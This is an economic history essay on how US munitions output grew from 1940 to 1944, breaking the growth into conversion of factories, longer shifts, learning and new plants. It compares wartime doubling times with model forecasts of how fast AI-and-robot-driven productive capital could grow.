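# Wartime Production Surges and the Doubling Time of Productive Capital

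## Two ways production can grow

Between 1940 and 1944, the United States increased its yearly output of munitions (including weapons, ammunition, warships and military aircraft) about twenty-eightfold. In the fastest period, output doubled in less than six months. The country did this by converting existing industries to war work and paying for new plants where the old ones couldn't produce enough.

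Production could also grow if machines made more machines and did the work that people do now. No industrial economy has worked this way, so estimates of how fast one could grow come from models. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an essay revised in May 2026, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. It estimates a doubling time of about one year if the economy reinvests everything, and about two years at moderate savings rates. A later essay in the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, adds further ways of speeding up production and gives a central estimate of four to eight months.

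American munitions output doubled about every ten months on average from 1940 to 1944. An economy that grew at 0.8 a year, close to one of the central results in Part 1, would also double in about ten months, but that means doubling its whole stock of factories, machines and infrastructure. The wartime figure covers only the yearly output of one class of goods. Some forecasts of robot production rely on wartime rates, but the war does not prove that a whole economy's capital stock has ever grown this fast.

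### Stocks, flows and doubling times

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as tanks per year. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of tank factories standing on 1 January. Productive capital is the stock of buildings, machines and infrastructure used to make other things. Capital goods are the newly made machines and structures that add to this stock. A lathe is a capital good because it can cut parts for tanks, tractors or another lathe. A tank is an end product and does not add to next year's capacity for making tanks.

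The doubling time of any quantity follows from its growth rate. If a quantity Q grows at a constant rate g, then Q(t) = Q₀e^(gt), and it reaches twice its starting value when e^(gt) = 2. The doubling time is therefore

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

For totals from two consecutive years, g is the natural logarithm of their ratio. Output that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10, and a doubling time of 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. The formula applies to both stocks and flows, and to a single year's growth even if the growth then stops, so the same doubling time can describe very different processes.

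### Four factors behind arms output

Suppose an economy has 100 identical factories, three of which make arms. The government converts another 51 to arms production, much as American car plants switched to making aircraft. Arms output rises eighteenfold, a little more than four doublings, but the economy still has 100 factories. Doubling arms output again would take 108 factories, more than the economy has.

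The general version needs four quantities. Let K be the whole stock of productive capital. Let u be utilisation, meaning how intensively the economy runs that capital, for example one shift a day or three. Let a be the yearly output from each unit of capital in use. Total output is then u × a × K. If the economy gives a capacity share s of this to arms, yearly arms output is

M = s × u × a × K.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln M = ln s + ln u + ln a + ln K, and differentiating with respect to time gives

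g_M = g_s + g_u + g_a + g_K.

The growth rate of arms output is the sum of four growth rates, and only the last of them is growth in productive capital.

If the share s rises from s₀ to s₁ while the other three factors stay fixed, output multiplies by s₁/s₀, which is log₂(s₁/s₀) doublings. Because s cannot exceed 1, an economy that starts at 3 per cent would get only about five doublings even if it turned everything over to arms, and one that starts at 25 per cent would get two. Any further growth would have to come from the other three factors, however long the war lasts.

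The practical ceiling lies well below 1, because soldiers and arms workers need food, clothing, coal and transport. Harrison (1988) compares the American, British, Soviet and German war economies in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. He judges that Britain reached its sustainable limit at roughly one defence worker and two civilian workers for each soldier. The Soviet Union went further in 1942, when about two-thirds of its national income went to the war, not counting foreign supplies. He doubts that it could have kept this up for more than a year.

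Growth slows long before the share reaches any ceiling. Suppose planners move 13 percentage points of capacity into arms every year. The first 13 points take the share from 3 to 16 per cent and multiply output more than fivefold. A later move from 40 to 53 per cent adds only a third. The growth rate falls because the same yearly addition is being made to a larger base.

Utilisation also has a ceiling, because a week has only 168 hours. A plant that runs one forty-hour shift can raise its hours at most 4.2-fold, a little over two doublings, and maintenance reduces that somewhat. Output per unit of capital in use has no equally hard limit, since managers learn and designs improve, but for a given product and method the easy gains come early.

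Capital that makes more of itself behaves differently. Suppose the economy puts a fraction i of its output into capital goods, and that capital wears out at a rate δ per year. Then

dK/dt = i × u × a × K − δK = gK, where g = i × u × a − δ.

The solution is K₀e^(gt), so at a constant g every doubling takes the same time. In the arms equation, output grows only while the share s is rising and is constant when s is constant. The capital equation gives continued growth even at a constant share i, because this year's output becomes part of next year's K.

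*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a case that combines both kinds of growth. A self-reproducing sector reinvests all its net output, which alone would make it grow at rate g, and the older economy also sends it a fixed fraction f of its own product Y every year. If the sector starts from nothing and Y stays roughly constant, its capital K follows dK/dt = gK + fY, so K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). A larger f means the sector reaches any given size sooner, but its long-run growth rate is still g.

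This assumes that g stays constant, which requires everything that limits production to grow along with K. In an ordinary economy it does not, because machines need workers and the workforce cannot grow as fast as the stock of machines. Models of self-reproducing capital therefore include whatever does the labour, such as robots and computers, in the capital stock. The von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given methods can grow if it reinvests all its net output, makes sense only under that definition. Raw materials can still run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that building the capital for two doublings of the economy with today's methods would use up most of the oil reserves.

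### American munitions output, 1940 to 1944

Raymond Goldsmith had headed the economics and planning division of the War Production Board, the federal agency that oversaw American war industry from January 1942. In 1946 he published estimates of munitions output for the major belligerents, valued at 1944 US munitions prices. Harrison reproduces them and adds his own estimates of the share of each country's net national product that went to the war. The table below shows both for the United States. It uses the version of the share that counts everything the country financed, including arms sent to allies, because Goldsmith's output figures also include those arms. The doublings and doubling times are calculated with the formulas above.

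| Year | Munitions output ($bn, 1944 prices) | Doubling time of output since the year before | Doublings of output | War share of net national product | Doublings from the share alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.5 | | | 3% | |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 7.6 months | 1.58 | 14% | 2.22 |
| 1942 | 20 | 5.6 months | 2.15 | 40% | 1.51 |
| 1943 | 38 | 13 months | 0.93 | 53% | 0.41 |
| 1944 | 42 | 83 months | 0.14 | 54% | 0.03 |
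| 1940–44 | ×28 | 10 months (average) | 4.81 | ×18 | 4.17 |

The doubling time lengthens from under six months to almost seven years within two years, as the share flattens out. Over the whole period, the rise in the share accounts for 4.17 of the 4.81 doublings, or 87 per cent. Harrison gives whole percentages, so his 3 per cent for 1940 could be anything between 2.5 and 3.5, which puts the contribution of the rising share between 82 and 92 per cent. Real gross national product rose by 41 per cent between 1940 and 1944, which accounts for another half a doubling. Only about a seventh of a doubling remains for everything else.

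The match is much worse year by year. In 1941 the war share rose almost fivefold while munitions output only tripled, and in 1942 output grew much faster than the share. Measured from 1941 instead of 1940, the war share accounts for only 60 per cent of the doublings. This is probably because war spending covers much besides munitions, and in 1941 a lot of it went into building. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, reproduce War Production Board figures that put war construction and new facilities at $21.6 billion in 1941, against $8.5 billion of munitions. By 1944 construction and facilities had fallen to $12.3 billion, while munitions had risen to $61.3 billion. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the slow start of the mobilisation, which most historians blame on muddled administration, may simply reflect the time it takes to build.

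Dividing munitions output itself by total output avoids the problem. The Board's munitions series for 1940 to 1944 runs 2.8, 8.5, 31.6, 56.4 and 61.3 billion dollars at 1943 unit costs. As a share of the economist John Kendrick's estimates of real gross domestic product, which also use 1943 prices, munitions rose from 2.1 per cent in 1940 to 5.5, 18, 30 and 30 per cent in the next four years. Munitions output multiplied by 22, or 4.45 doublings. The rise in the munitions share accounts for 3.85 of these, or 86 per cent, and the growth of the whole economy for 0.60. The percentage hardly changes if the count starts in 1941. This calculation seems more reliable than the first, though it gives nearly the same result.

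Growth in national income reduced what civilians had to give up for the war, but most of the increase in arms production came from shifting output to war. Harrison calculates that growth was large enough to supply all but a third of the increase in domestically financed war outlays. Most of the additional output went to war, so civilians did not have to give up anything like half of their previous consumption. If the war share had stayed at 3 per cent, however, a 41 per cent larger economy would have produced only about 41 per cent more arms, not 28 times as many.

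Much of the growth came from idle resources. Tassava's survey of the American war economy gives an unemployment rate of 14.6 per cent in 1940 and 1.2 per cent in 1944. That leaves a modest role for the capital stock, K. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* gives an estimate that federal investment raised productive capacity by as much as 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, K contributes less than six-tenths of a doubling over the war.

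The contrast also shows up between industries. In the historian Alan Milward's indices of American manufacturing, which Tassava reproduces, aircraft output rose more than elevenfold between 1940 and 1944, while steel output rose by half. Aircraft makers could draw on plant and labour previously used for other work. Steelmakers already served the whole economy, so they could redirect steel to different customers but needed more mills or more hours to produce much more of it.

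Other countries offer a rough test, because they entered 1940 with very different war shares. Germany was already putting 36 per cent of its national product into the war, Britain 31 per cent and the Soviet Union 20 per cent. On Goldsmith's figures, their munitions output went through 1.5 to 1.7 doublings by 1944, averaging about two and a half years each, while American output doubled nearly five times. This is consistent with output growing faster where there is more room to raise the war share. The comparison is imperfect because bombing hit Britain and Germany, and invasion cut Soviet national income by more than two-fifths. In Britain, changes in the war share and total output together explain well under half of the growth between 1940 and 1944. The rest, a full doubling, may have come from plants that opened after 1940 and from practice in running them.

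### Why the American surge flattened

Monthly figures show changes in the pace of munitions production that yearly totals obscure. Landon-Lane and Rockoff fitted trends to the War Production Board's monthly index of munitions output. They found that the index rose by 0.65 points a month before January 1942 and by 4.35 points a month from then until December 1943, then fell by 0.77 points a month.

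A constant gain of 4.35 points a month is linear growth. Doubling from 25 points takes just under six months, from 50 points eleven and a half, and from 100 points twenty-three. If the stock reproduced itself, its monthly gain would grow in proportion to its size. At the 1942 doubling time, that gain would have increased about seventeenfold over those two years. Landon-Lane and Rockoff were looking for breaks in the trend and did not test a straight line against an exponential curve, so the linear fit is suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, a programme of conversion and hiring would produce steady gains, and such gains are hard to reconcile with compounding.

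They also compared the monthly growth of munitions output with the number of unemployed people in the previous month, from January 1942 to the peak. They estimated that each halving of unemployment went with a fall of nearly six percentage points in monthly growth. This fits the idea that the surge drew on idle labour and slowed as that labour ran out. But the regression explains only about a third of the variation, and many other things changed in those two years while unemployment fell.

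Demand was one of those other things. By the middle of 1943, when munitions output stood at 86 per cent of its wartime maximum, it had become clear that the country was making, or would soon be making, enough weapons to win. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the later declines to cuts in orders, since mill capacity was more than adequate. Harrison likewise thinks that the United States never came near excessive mobilisation. So the American share stopped rising at 54 per cent partly because the armed forces had stopped asking for more. It would soon have stopped anyway, because even producing nothing but war goods would have less than doubled it.

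### Prices and coverage

The doubling times in the table look more exact than they are. For 1942 to 1943, Goldsmith's series gives 13 months and the War Production Board's gives 14. The economist Simon Kuznets's estimates imply 16 months by his preferred method and 22 by another. Kendrick's figures for national security spending, which covers more than munitions, give 19. These differences don't change the overall picture, but a forecaster's doubling time for that year could be anywhere from about one year to nearly two, depending on the source.

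Part of the disagreement comes from prices. Adding tanks to bombers requires a price for each, and wartime prices are poor guides to value. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that the government awarded many contracts at cost plus a fee, and that weapons changed so fast that prewar and postwar prices are of little help. Goldsmith and the Board both used prices from late in the war. If the goods whose output grew fastest also fell most in cost, as long production runs would suggest, measuring output at 1940 prices would show an even steeper rise.

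Kuznets's two methods treat efficiency differently. He estimated that in early 1943 the war industries were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939, because they were still learning. War output rose fivefold between 1941 and 1943 if valued by the resources that went into it, and six and a half times if valued as finished products, with an allowance for improving efficiency. The gap, about four-tenths of a doubling, belongs to *a* in the formula rather than to *s*. Shares based on finished output, including the 86 per cent above, therefore overstate the contribution of moving capacity, because they include some growth that came from learning.

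Figures for output per worker have the opposite defect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's index for the munitions industries rises from 13 in September 1940 to 100 in September 1943, nearly an eightfold gain. But those industries already employed 4.4 million people in 1940, when the country made few weapons, so most of those workers must have been making civilian goods. When they switched to arms, measured productivity jumped, although much of the increase came from the change of product.

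The number of doublings also depends on the starting year. Goldsmith's average for 1935 to 1939 was only $0.3 billion a year, so starting there adds another 2.3 doublings from sums that were tiny relative to the national product. Definitions of the share also vary, but this has less effect on its growth. In 1944 military spending was 54 per cent of net national product but only 42 per cent of gross national product, because the gross figure includes depreciation and indirect taxes. At constant 1939 prices the share of gross national product was 40 per cent, so relative prices evidently moved too little to explain the rise in the share.

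The total output figures are the most contested. Higgs argues in *Wartime Prosperity?* that the United States ran a command economy during the war, and that some standard measures for 1942 to 1946 are inaccurate while others make no conceptual sense. Jaworski and Fishback (2014) agree in *World War II* that revised data give a less favorable view of the private economy. Field adds that the mix of goods and the implicit prices of the war years were unique to the period. If these critics are right and real output grew by less than the official series show, the division between the four factors shifts further towards s, because the same number of munitions would have taken up a larger part of a smaller economy.

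## Converted factories, transferred workers and longer hours

The war share of American output rose because workers switched from making civilian goods to making war goods. The car industry employed about 516,000 people in 1940 and sold 3.7 million cars that year. At the end of the 1930s its business was almost entirely civilian, but by the summer of 1942 it made very little besides war goods.

### How car production ended

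*Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, describes the car industry's conversion to defence production. The conversion began slowly, and in 1940 only 8 per cent of the industry's workforce had moved to defence work. Car sales were recovering from the Depression, while arms contracts required new tools and factories that would have little use after the war.

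In April 1941 William Knudsen asked the companies to cut car output by 20 per cent for six months, starting in August. Knudsen was a former president of General Motors who ran the Office of Production Management, the federal agency then in charge of arms production. The companies largely agreed, partly because the cut applied to a year of record output and they would lose few sales. A rival agency thought this far too little and announced a 50 per cent cut. After a dispute between the agencies, Knudsen ordered a cut of 43 per cent over the year from August 1941 to July 1942.

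Officials were reluctant to go further. Field (2018) explains in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that they feared factories and workers would stand idle between the end of car production and the arrival of arms orders. The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended their reluctance. The government banned sales of new cars from 1 January 1942, and the War Production Board, at its first meeting, told the companies to stop making cars once they had filled their January quotas. Production ended on 22 February. Dealers still held 520,000 unsold cars, which people could buy only with a special permit. The companies did not start making cars for civilians again until the second half of 1945.

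The companies then cleared their plants. They sent half-finished assemblies to be melted down, along with many specialised tools and dies (shaped metal blocks that press sheet steel into parts such as car doors). Before a plant could make anything for the army, engineers had to plan a new layout and order machinery, and workers had to learn the new job. Even so, defence work in the industry grew by 46 per cent in the first two months after the stop. Wanek reports that by July 1942 an estimated 95.1 per cent of the industry was on defence production.

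The industry's defence share rose from 8 to 95 per cent in roughly two years, which is about 3.6 doublings. This estimate is rough because the 1940 figure covers workers, while the 1942 figure describes the industry as a whole. Once the share had reached 95 per cent, converting the rest of the industry could have raised its arms output by only another 5 per cent.

Some firms switched faster because they had practised. Before the war the army placed "educational orders", contracts that paid a manufacturer to study a weapon's design and test how to mass-produce it. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that one such order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. The War Department also surveyed 25,000 private plants in peacetime and judged about 10,000 suitable for war production.

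### What the old plants could make

Nobody knew in 1941 how much of the car industry could be converted. Early estimates ran from 15 to 50 per cent of its plant, with the carmakers' own at the low end. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate figures, and a Senate committee noted that the carmakers changed their minds only when they could no longer make cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the carmakers misled the government on purpose.

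By October 1941 the car industry planned to do 62 per cent of its defence work in new plants that the government paid for, and 38 per cent in converted plants. These figures probably understate how much of the existing plant could be converted, because the companies were still using it to make cars. A breakdown from late 1942 would better show what was technically possible.

Some military equipment was much easier to make in converted civilian factories than others. Military trucks and jeeps were similar enough to civilian vehicles that companies made most of them in converted factories, and the United States built nearly 2.4 million military trucks between 1942 and 1945. Few civilian factories did anything similar to making ammunition, so the government had to build new ones. Tanks, aircraft and warships needed both converted and new factories. Car plants could make many of the parts, but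 final assembly often required larger buildings with reinforced floors and a different layout.

Tooling was often harder to convert than floor space. A die for a car door, unlike a general-purpose lathe, can't be used to make anything else. Companies adapted some of their machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal, but often needed entirely new sets. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for the same purpose at its Dodge plant in Chicago, and by late 1943 it had only three-quarters of them. Delivery took six to twelve months because the small machine-tool industry had far more orders than it could fill. Manufacturers made the delay worse by ordering many of their tools only after settling the main contract.

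Engineering staff may have been the most useful resource the carmakers transferred. They had learned to alter a production line quickly through annual model changes, and arms designs changed constantly. Ford spent 48,000 engineering hours and 290,000 hours of retooling on 372 changes to the initial design of the B-24 bomber. It kept production going by building aircraft in batches, finishing a set number to the old design while it prepared the line for the next design.

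### Tanks

American tank production started almost from nothing. Between 1920 and 1935 the army built 35 tanks, all by hand and to different designs. Only two educational orders had gone to tank production, and neither did much to prepare manufacturers. In 1940, after German armour had overrun France, the army turned first to locomotive builders, who were used to making a few large machines at a time. Knudsen wanted mass production, so he approached Chrysler.

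The government paid for a new factory, the Detroit Tank Arsenal, rather than have Chrysler convert a car plant. Construction began in September 1940 and finished the following April. Chrysler needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialised fixtures, which hold parts in place while machines work on them, before it could build its first tank model, the M3. It had barely started production when the army declared the M3 obsolete and replaced it with the M4 Sherman.

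The United States produced 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. The doubling time of yearly output was therefore 3.3 months from 1940 to 1941, 4.6 months from 1941 to 1942, and just over four years from 1942 to 1943.

The reasons for the slowdown changed over time. A shortage of steel tracks delayed more than 10,000 tanks in November 1942, according to Wanek. By 1943, the country had more tank factories than it needed. Sixteen plants could have built 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the army had cut its requirements. Four of the plants closed before the end of the year.

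Car companies ran the plants that made more than half of the country's 88,410 wartime tanks. But two new factories, the Detroit arsenal and one run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, built 35,371 of them, or two-fifths, so tanks are a poor example of factory conversion in the narrow sense. The car industry contributed mainly management, engineering and parts suppliers, whose components the Detroit arsenal increasingly just assembled.

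### Idle workers and added shifts

New and converted plants needed workers, and in 1940 many people were unemployed. *U.S. Production in World War II* (Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1996) puts unemployment at 8.12 million that year and 0.67 million in 1944. Over the same period, employment outside farming rose from 38 million to 45 million, while farming lost half a million workers. Manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944.

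Factory jobs rose by 63 per cent, or 0.7 of a doubling, while munitions output doubled more than four times. Hiring the unemployed cannot explain most of the surge. More workers already had jobs in industry and changed what they made, as the car workers did.

The armed forces also took workers away. They grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to more than 12 million in 1945, an increase larger than the number of unemployed people in 1940. Employers filled part of the gap by hiring women, teenagers and older people who had not been looking for work.

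Economists disagree about how long the slack lasted. Some think the economy had no spare capacity by 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, dates the change from surplus to shortage to 1942, and points out that barely 5 per cent of the defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war had taken place by Pearl Harbor. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions growth slowed as unemployment fell after January 1942, which supports the later date.

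The Institute for National Strategic Studies study attributes the surge to conversion and generous government funding, not to a production "miracle". In its comparison, total industrial production grew by 45 per cent from 1941 to 1944 and by 38 per cent from 1921 to 1924. The 1920s figure is somewhat inflated because 1921 was a slump year, but industry as a whole still grew only slightly faster in wartime than it had in that peacetime recovery.

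Factories could also run for longer. The best measurements come from the economist Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023), a study of aircraft plants that uses the monthly reports manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. Its measure of utilisation is the hours people actually worked, as a percentage of the hours they would have worked if every shift of the week, day and night, had been as full as the Monday morning one.

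The normal score before and after the war was about 35 per cent, or some 60 hours a week. The median airframe plant reached 52 per cent, or about 87 hours a week, at the end of 1942. That is a gain of slightly under 50 per cent, or 0.57 of a doubling. It is far below the theoretical limit because the typical plant was still empty or thinly staffed for almost half the week.

Workers in the median plant averaged nearly 50 hours a week in 1942, compared with an average of 40.6 hours across American manufacturing in 1941. The utilisation figure already includes these longer weeks, so adding the two gains together would count the extra hours twice.

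By 1943 the average week had fallen to about 45 hours and plants were using fewer of their available shifts, yet aircraft output was still rising fast. Some of the later growth must therefore have come from higher output per hour.

### Learning by doing

The usual explanation for this is learning by doing, the tendency of workers and managers to need less time for each unit as they make more of them. Engineers had noticed it in aircraft factories before the war. The standard formula for the hours needed to make the Nth unit is

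h(N) = h₁N^(−b),

where h₁ is the time for the first unit and b measures how fast people learn. If b is 0.32, every doubling of the cumulative total cuts the hours per unit by 20 per cent.

If a plant makes the same number of units every month, the formula gives rapid productivity gains at first and slower ones later. Cumulative output N is then proportional to time t, so output per hour grows in proportion to t^b, and its growth rate is b/t. With b at 0.32, productivity grows at 32 per cent a year at the end of the first year and at 8 per cent a year at the end of the fourth. Learning can keep productivity growing at a constant rate only if cumulative output grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows at rate g, productivity grows at rate bg.

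Economists have often cited the Liberty ships as evidence of learning by doing. Eighteen American yards built 2,710 of these standard cargo ships, and the hours needed per ship fell steeply as the yards completed more of them. But the yards were changing in other ways too, and if a yard installs more equipment while it completes more ships, the effect of the equipment can be mistaken for the effect of experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to assemble data on investment in each yard and on the quality of the ships. Estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to whether the calculation included the new capital data.

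The ships also got worse. In a working paper of the same title, Thompson (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme, and found that as output per worker rose, so did capital per worker and the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Counting ships per worker gives a ship with a weak hull the same weight as a sound one. The yards probably learned, but less than the hours alone suggest.

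Earlier studies had reported that shipyards quickly forgot what they had learned, so that experience from a few months back did little to raise productivity. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data that accounted for changes in the mix of ships, and estimated a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero.

### Orders and productivity in aircraft plants

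Aircraft production has a further problem as evidence for learning, because the government gave its orders to the plants it expected to deliver. A plant that was efficient from the start would build up a large cumulative output, and in a simple learning curve its efficiency would look like the result of experience. Ilzetzki shows that this happened, since production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive in the preceding twelve months.

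His solution relies on the military's reasons for changing its orders. He divides aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicts each production line's monthly output from the output of the same type at all other plants. The military chose between types mainly in response to the fighting. In August 1943, for example, 376 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and 60 of them did not return. After that, commanders wanted escorts for their bombers, whether or not any particular factory had become good at making fighters.

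The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, which make 204 combinations of plant and model. For each of these production lines, Ilzetzki estimates, in simplified form,

y(t+h) − y(t−1) = β_h × D(t) + past output + line effect + month effect.

Here y is the logarithm of output per hour, and D is the logarithm of the line's output in month t as predicted from the other plants. The coefficient β_h gives the percentage change in productivity h months after a 1 per cent rise in orders. The line effect allows for lasting differences between production lines, and the month effect removes changes common to all lines in a given month.

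Within a year, β is about one-third, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in a line's orders relative to the others raises its productivity by about a third of 1 per cent. Extrapolating to a doubling of relative orders gives a productivity gain of about 26 per cent, though that is a far larger change than the estimate describes. The result is similar for total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together. It also holds after allowing for added shifts and investment in equipment, so longer hours and more machines don't fully explain it.

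Plants with above-median utilisation at the start had a 60 per cent larger gain in output per hour than the others, and about twice the gain in total factor productivity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A full plant has more reason to find a better method because it has no spare shifts to use for a new order. The high-utilisation plants moved about a tenth of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in orders, and they seem to have been quicker to replace custom building with line production. The peer-reviewed version, Ilzetzki (2024), keeps the finding that gains were concentrated in plants under pressure.

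The study is less clear about whether this was lasting learning. A line with high current output usually has high cumulative output too, so the effects of current orders and experience are hard to separate in the data. When Ilzetzki allows for current production, the effect of experience fades very quickly. He does not reject learning by doing, and says that his results could fit learning combined with substantial forgetting. Such forgetting would fit poorly with Thompson's finding for the shipyards, though aircraft designs changed much more often than the Liberty ship's.

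Productivity also accounted for the smaller part of the growth in the number of aircraft produced. After January 1942 that number rose about 3.5-fold, while hours worked and factory floor space each rose about 2.5-fold. Output therefore doubled 1.81 times and inputs 1.32 times, so the added hours and floor space account for nearly three-quarters of the increase. Ilzetzki puts the remaining productivity gain at 35 per cent. Measured by aircraft weight instead of number, the gain is about 250 per cent, because the aircraft were getting bigger.

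### Why manufacturing productivity could fall

If aircraft plants were improving this quickly, one would expect manufacturing as a whole to have improved as well. Field finds that it did not. He compares 1941 with 1948 because both were close to peacetime conditions, with civilian goods selling at something like market prices. His method subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth.

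In the 2018 working paper, output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, labour by 1.94 and privately owned capital by 3.90, which gives productivity growth of −0.55 per cent a year. Field later added government-owned factories, which raised capital growth to 6.75 per cent. With output and labour growth unchanged, productivity growth drops to −1.40 per cent a year, the rate in Field's 2025 article. At that rate, productivity fell by about 9 per cent over the seven years. Between 1929 and 1941, manufacturing productivity had grown by about 3 per cent a year.

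The revision shows that the result depends heavily on whether government plant is counted. Much of that plant was specialised for weapons that nobody ordered after 1945, so part of the fall in productivity reflects capital that peacetime industry could not use well. Output per hour of labour, a more favourable measure because it leaves out capital, was almost exactly flat over the seven years that included the wartime production drive.

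Manufacturing productivity appears to have fallen faster during the war years alone. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that it fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945. He treats these estimates as less certain than the 1941–48 figure. About 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had only one real buyer and no market price. The official index of industrial production is little help, because by 1944 more than half of it was based on hours worked, marked up by an assumed rate of productivity growth.

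The plant studies and Field's totals can both be right. Suppose a car factory makes goods worth 100 for each day of work. It switches to bombers, and in the first year its output is worth only 60 a day, because the tools are new and the workers are still learning. Productivity then grows by 25 per cent a year for two years and reaches 94. Anyone who studies only the bomber line will find rapid improvement, even though the factory is still 6 per cent less productive than it was when it made cars.

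Field gives a similar example with successive bombers. A plant makes B-24s at falling cost, stops to retool, and starts again on the larger B-29 at a much higher cost, which then also falls. Costs are falling at nearly every moment, but productivity need not be higher at the end than at the start. Whether it is depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also three times as good, bomber prices did not rise, and if it was only twice as good, a third of its price was inflation. The military bought both aircraft directly, so no market established their relative value.

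Ilzetzki's method also excludes, by design, what Field measures. The month effect removes anything that raised or lowered productivity on all production lines at once, including the shortages, hoarding and stoppages that Field describes from 1942 onwards. Separate effects for each aircraft model remove the drop in productivity when a plant switches to a new model. Ilzetzki also leaves out lines that ran for less than six months or made fewer than 100 aircraft. These choices are sensible for measuring how a plant responds to orders, but they make the result a poor guide to total efficiency.

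Economists still disagree about whether the war raised productivity permanently. Robert Gordon has argued that it did, because people do not forget what they have learned. Field accepts that people learned a great deal about particular models and something about making aircraft in quantity, but finds almost no lessons that carried over to the rest of manufacturing. Production of nearly all the main wartime aircraft stopped by 1945 or soon after. Shipyards also stopped building Liberty ships, so skills specific to those ships were no longer used, even if workers kept them. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 per cent in 1944 and 2.7 per cent in 1948.

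Field also thinks that the skills behind the surge predated the war. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), he argues that productivity gains in the 1930s left the economy able to produce far more in 1941 than in 1929. On this view, the wartime factories mostly applied methods that carmakers and appliance makers already knew. Field's manufacturing evidence seems stronger than Gordon's on this point, though nobody can observe how productivity would have developed without the war.

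### Gains that could be repeated

The largest gains could happen only once. Carmakers that had moved 95 per cent of their industry to defence work had little left to convert, and employers could not draw again on unemployed people who had already found jobs or joined the army. Aircraft plants that had reached 52 per cent utilisation could not have doubled their output even by running fully staffed day and night. Each plant could also switch from custom building to line production only once, although it could improve the line later. A country could use these sources again in another war only if it had first returned to civilian production and again had idle workers and unused night shifts.

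Each new weapon raised costs during the changeover, and learning then brought them down again. A plant under growing pressure from orders could keep finding better methods, but Ilzetzki estimates that orders had to double roughly three times for productivity to double once. Learning therefore adds to growth that already has another cause, and it could not have kept arms output doubling every few months once the conversions were complete and orders levelled off.

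## What happened to the stock of productive capital in wartime

The United States built new plants on a very large scale where it could not convert civilian factories. Jaworski and Fishback put new capital investment during the war at over $26 billion, about three times the value of all the munitions the country made in 1941. If most weapons came from new factories, the surge depended more on construction than on conversion, and the war may be better evidence than it first appears of how fast productive capital can grow.

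### New plants and who paid for them

Companies were wary of owning arms factories that might stand empty after the war, so the federal government paid for most of them. Under the Emergency Plant Facility programme, a company built a plant and the government reimbursed the company over five years. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, owned its plants and had contractors run them. Both arrangements gave the contractor an option to buy the plant when the war ended. The Corporation spent some $7 billion, about 20 times as much as the reimbursement programme, and its plants made up 10 to 13 per cent of American industrial capacity in June 1945.

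Jaworski and Fishback say that the federal government financed nearly three-quarters of the $26 billion, but their figure for federal spending on new facilities and equipment, $17 billion, is only about two-thirds of it. The government's share was higher still in the aircraft industry, where it met almost 90 per cent of the cost of expansion and conversion, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history.

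The aircraft industry also provides the strongest evidence against the view that wartime production grew mainly through the conversion of existing plants. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies study, the industry's production floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943, or 3.7 doublings. The number of aircraft built per year doubled 4.0 times between 1939 and 1944, so floor space grew almost as much. Some of the added space was in converted buildings, but converted car plants cannot account for most of the expansion. The value of the industry's facilities rose from $114 million to almost $4 billion, and 40 of the 81 engine and propeller plants operating in 1943 were new, nearly all of them considerably larger than the old ones.

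Some materials industries grew just as quickly. According to Field, aluminium capacity rose from 325 million pounds a year in 1939 to 2.3 billion in 1943, which is a doubling about every 17 months. Rubber is a more extreme case, because the war cut off natural rubber from the Far East and the country had almost no synthetic rubber industry to expand and no old plant to convert. Synthetic rubber output still rose from 28,000 tons in 1942 to 922,000 in 1945, doubling every seven months, which was faster than the average for munitions. (Field prints these figures in millions of tons, evidently a slip for thousands.)

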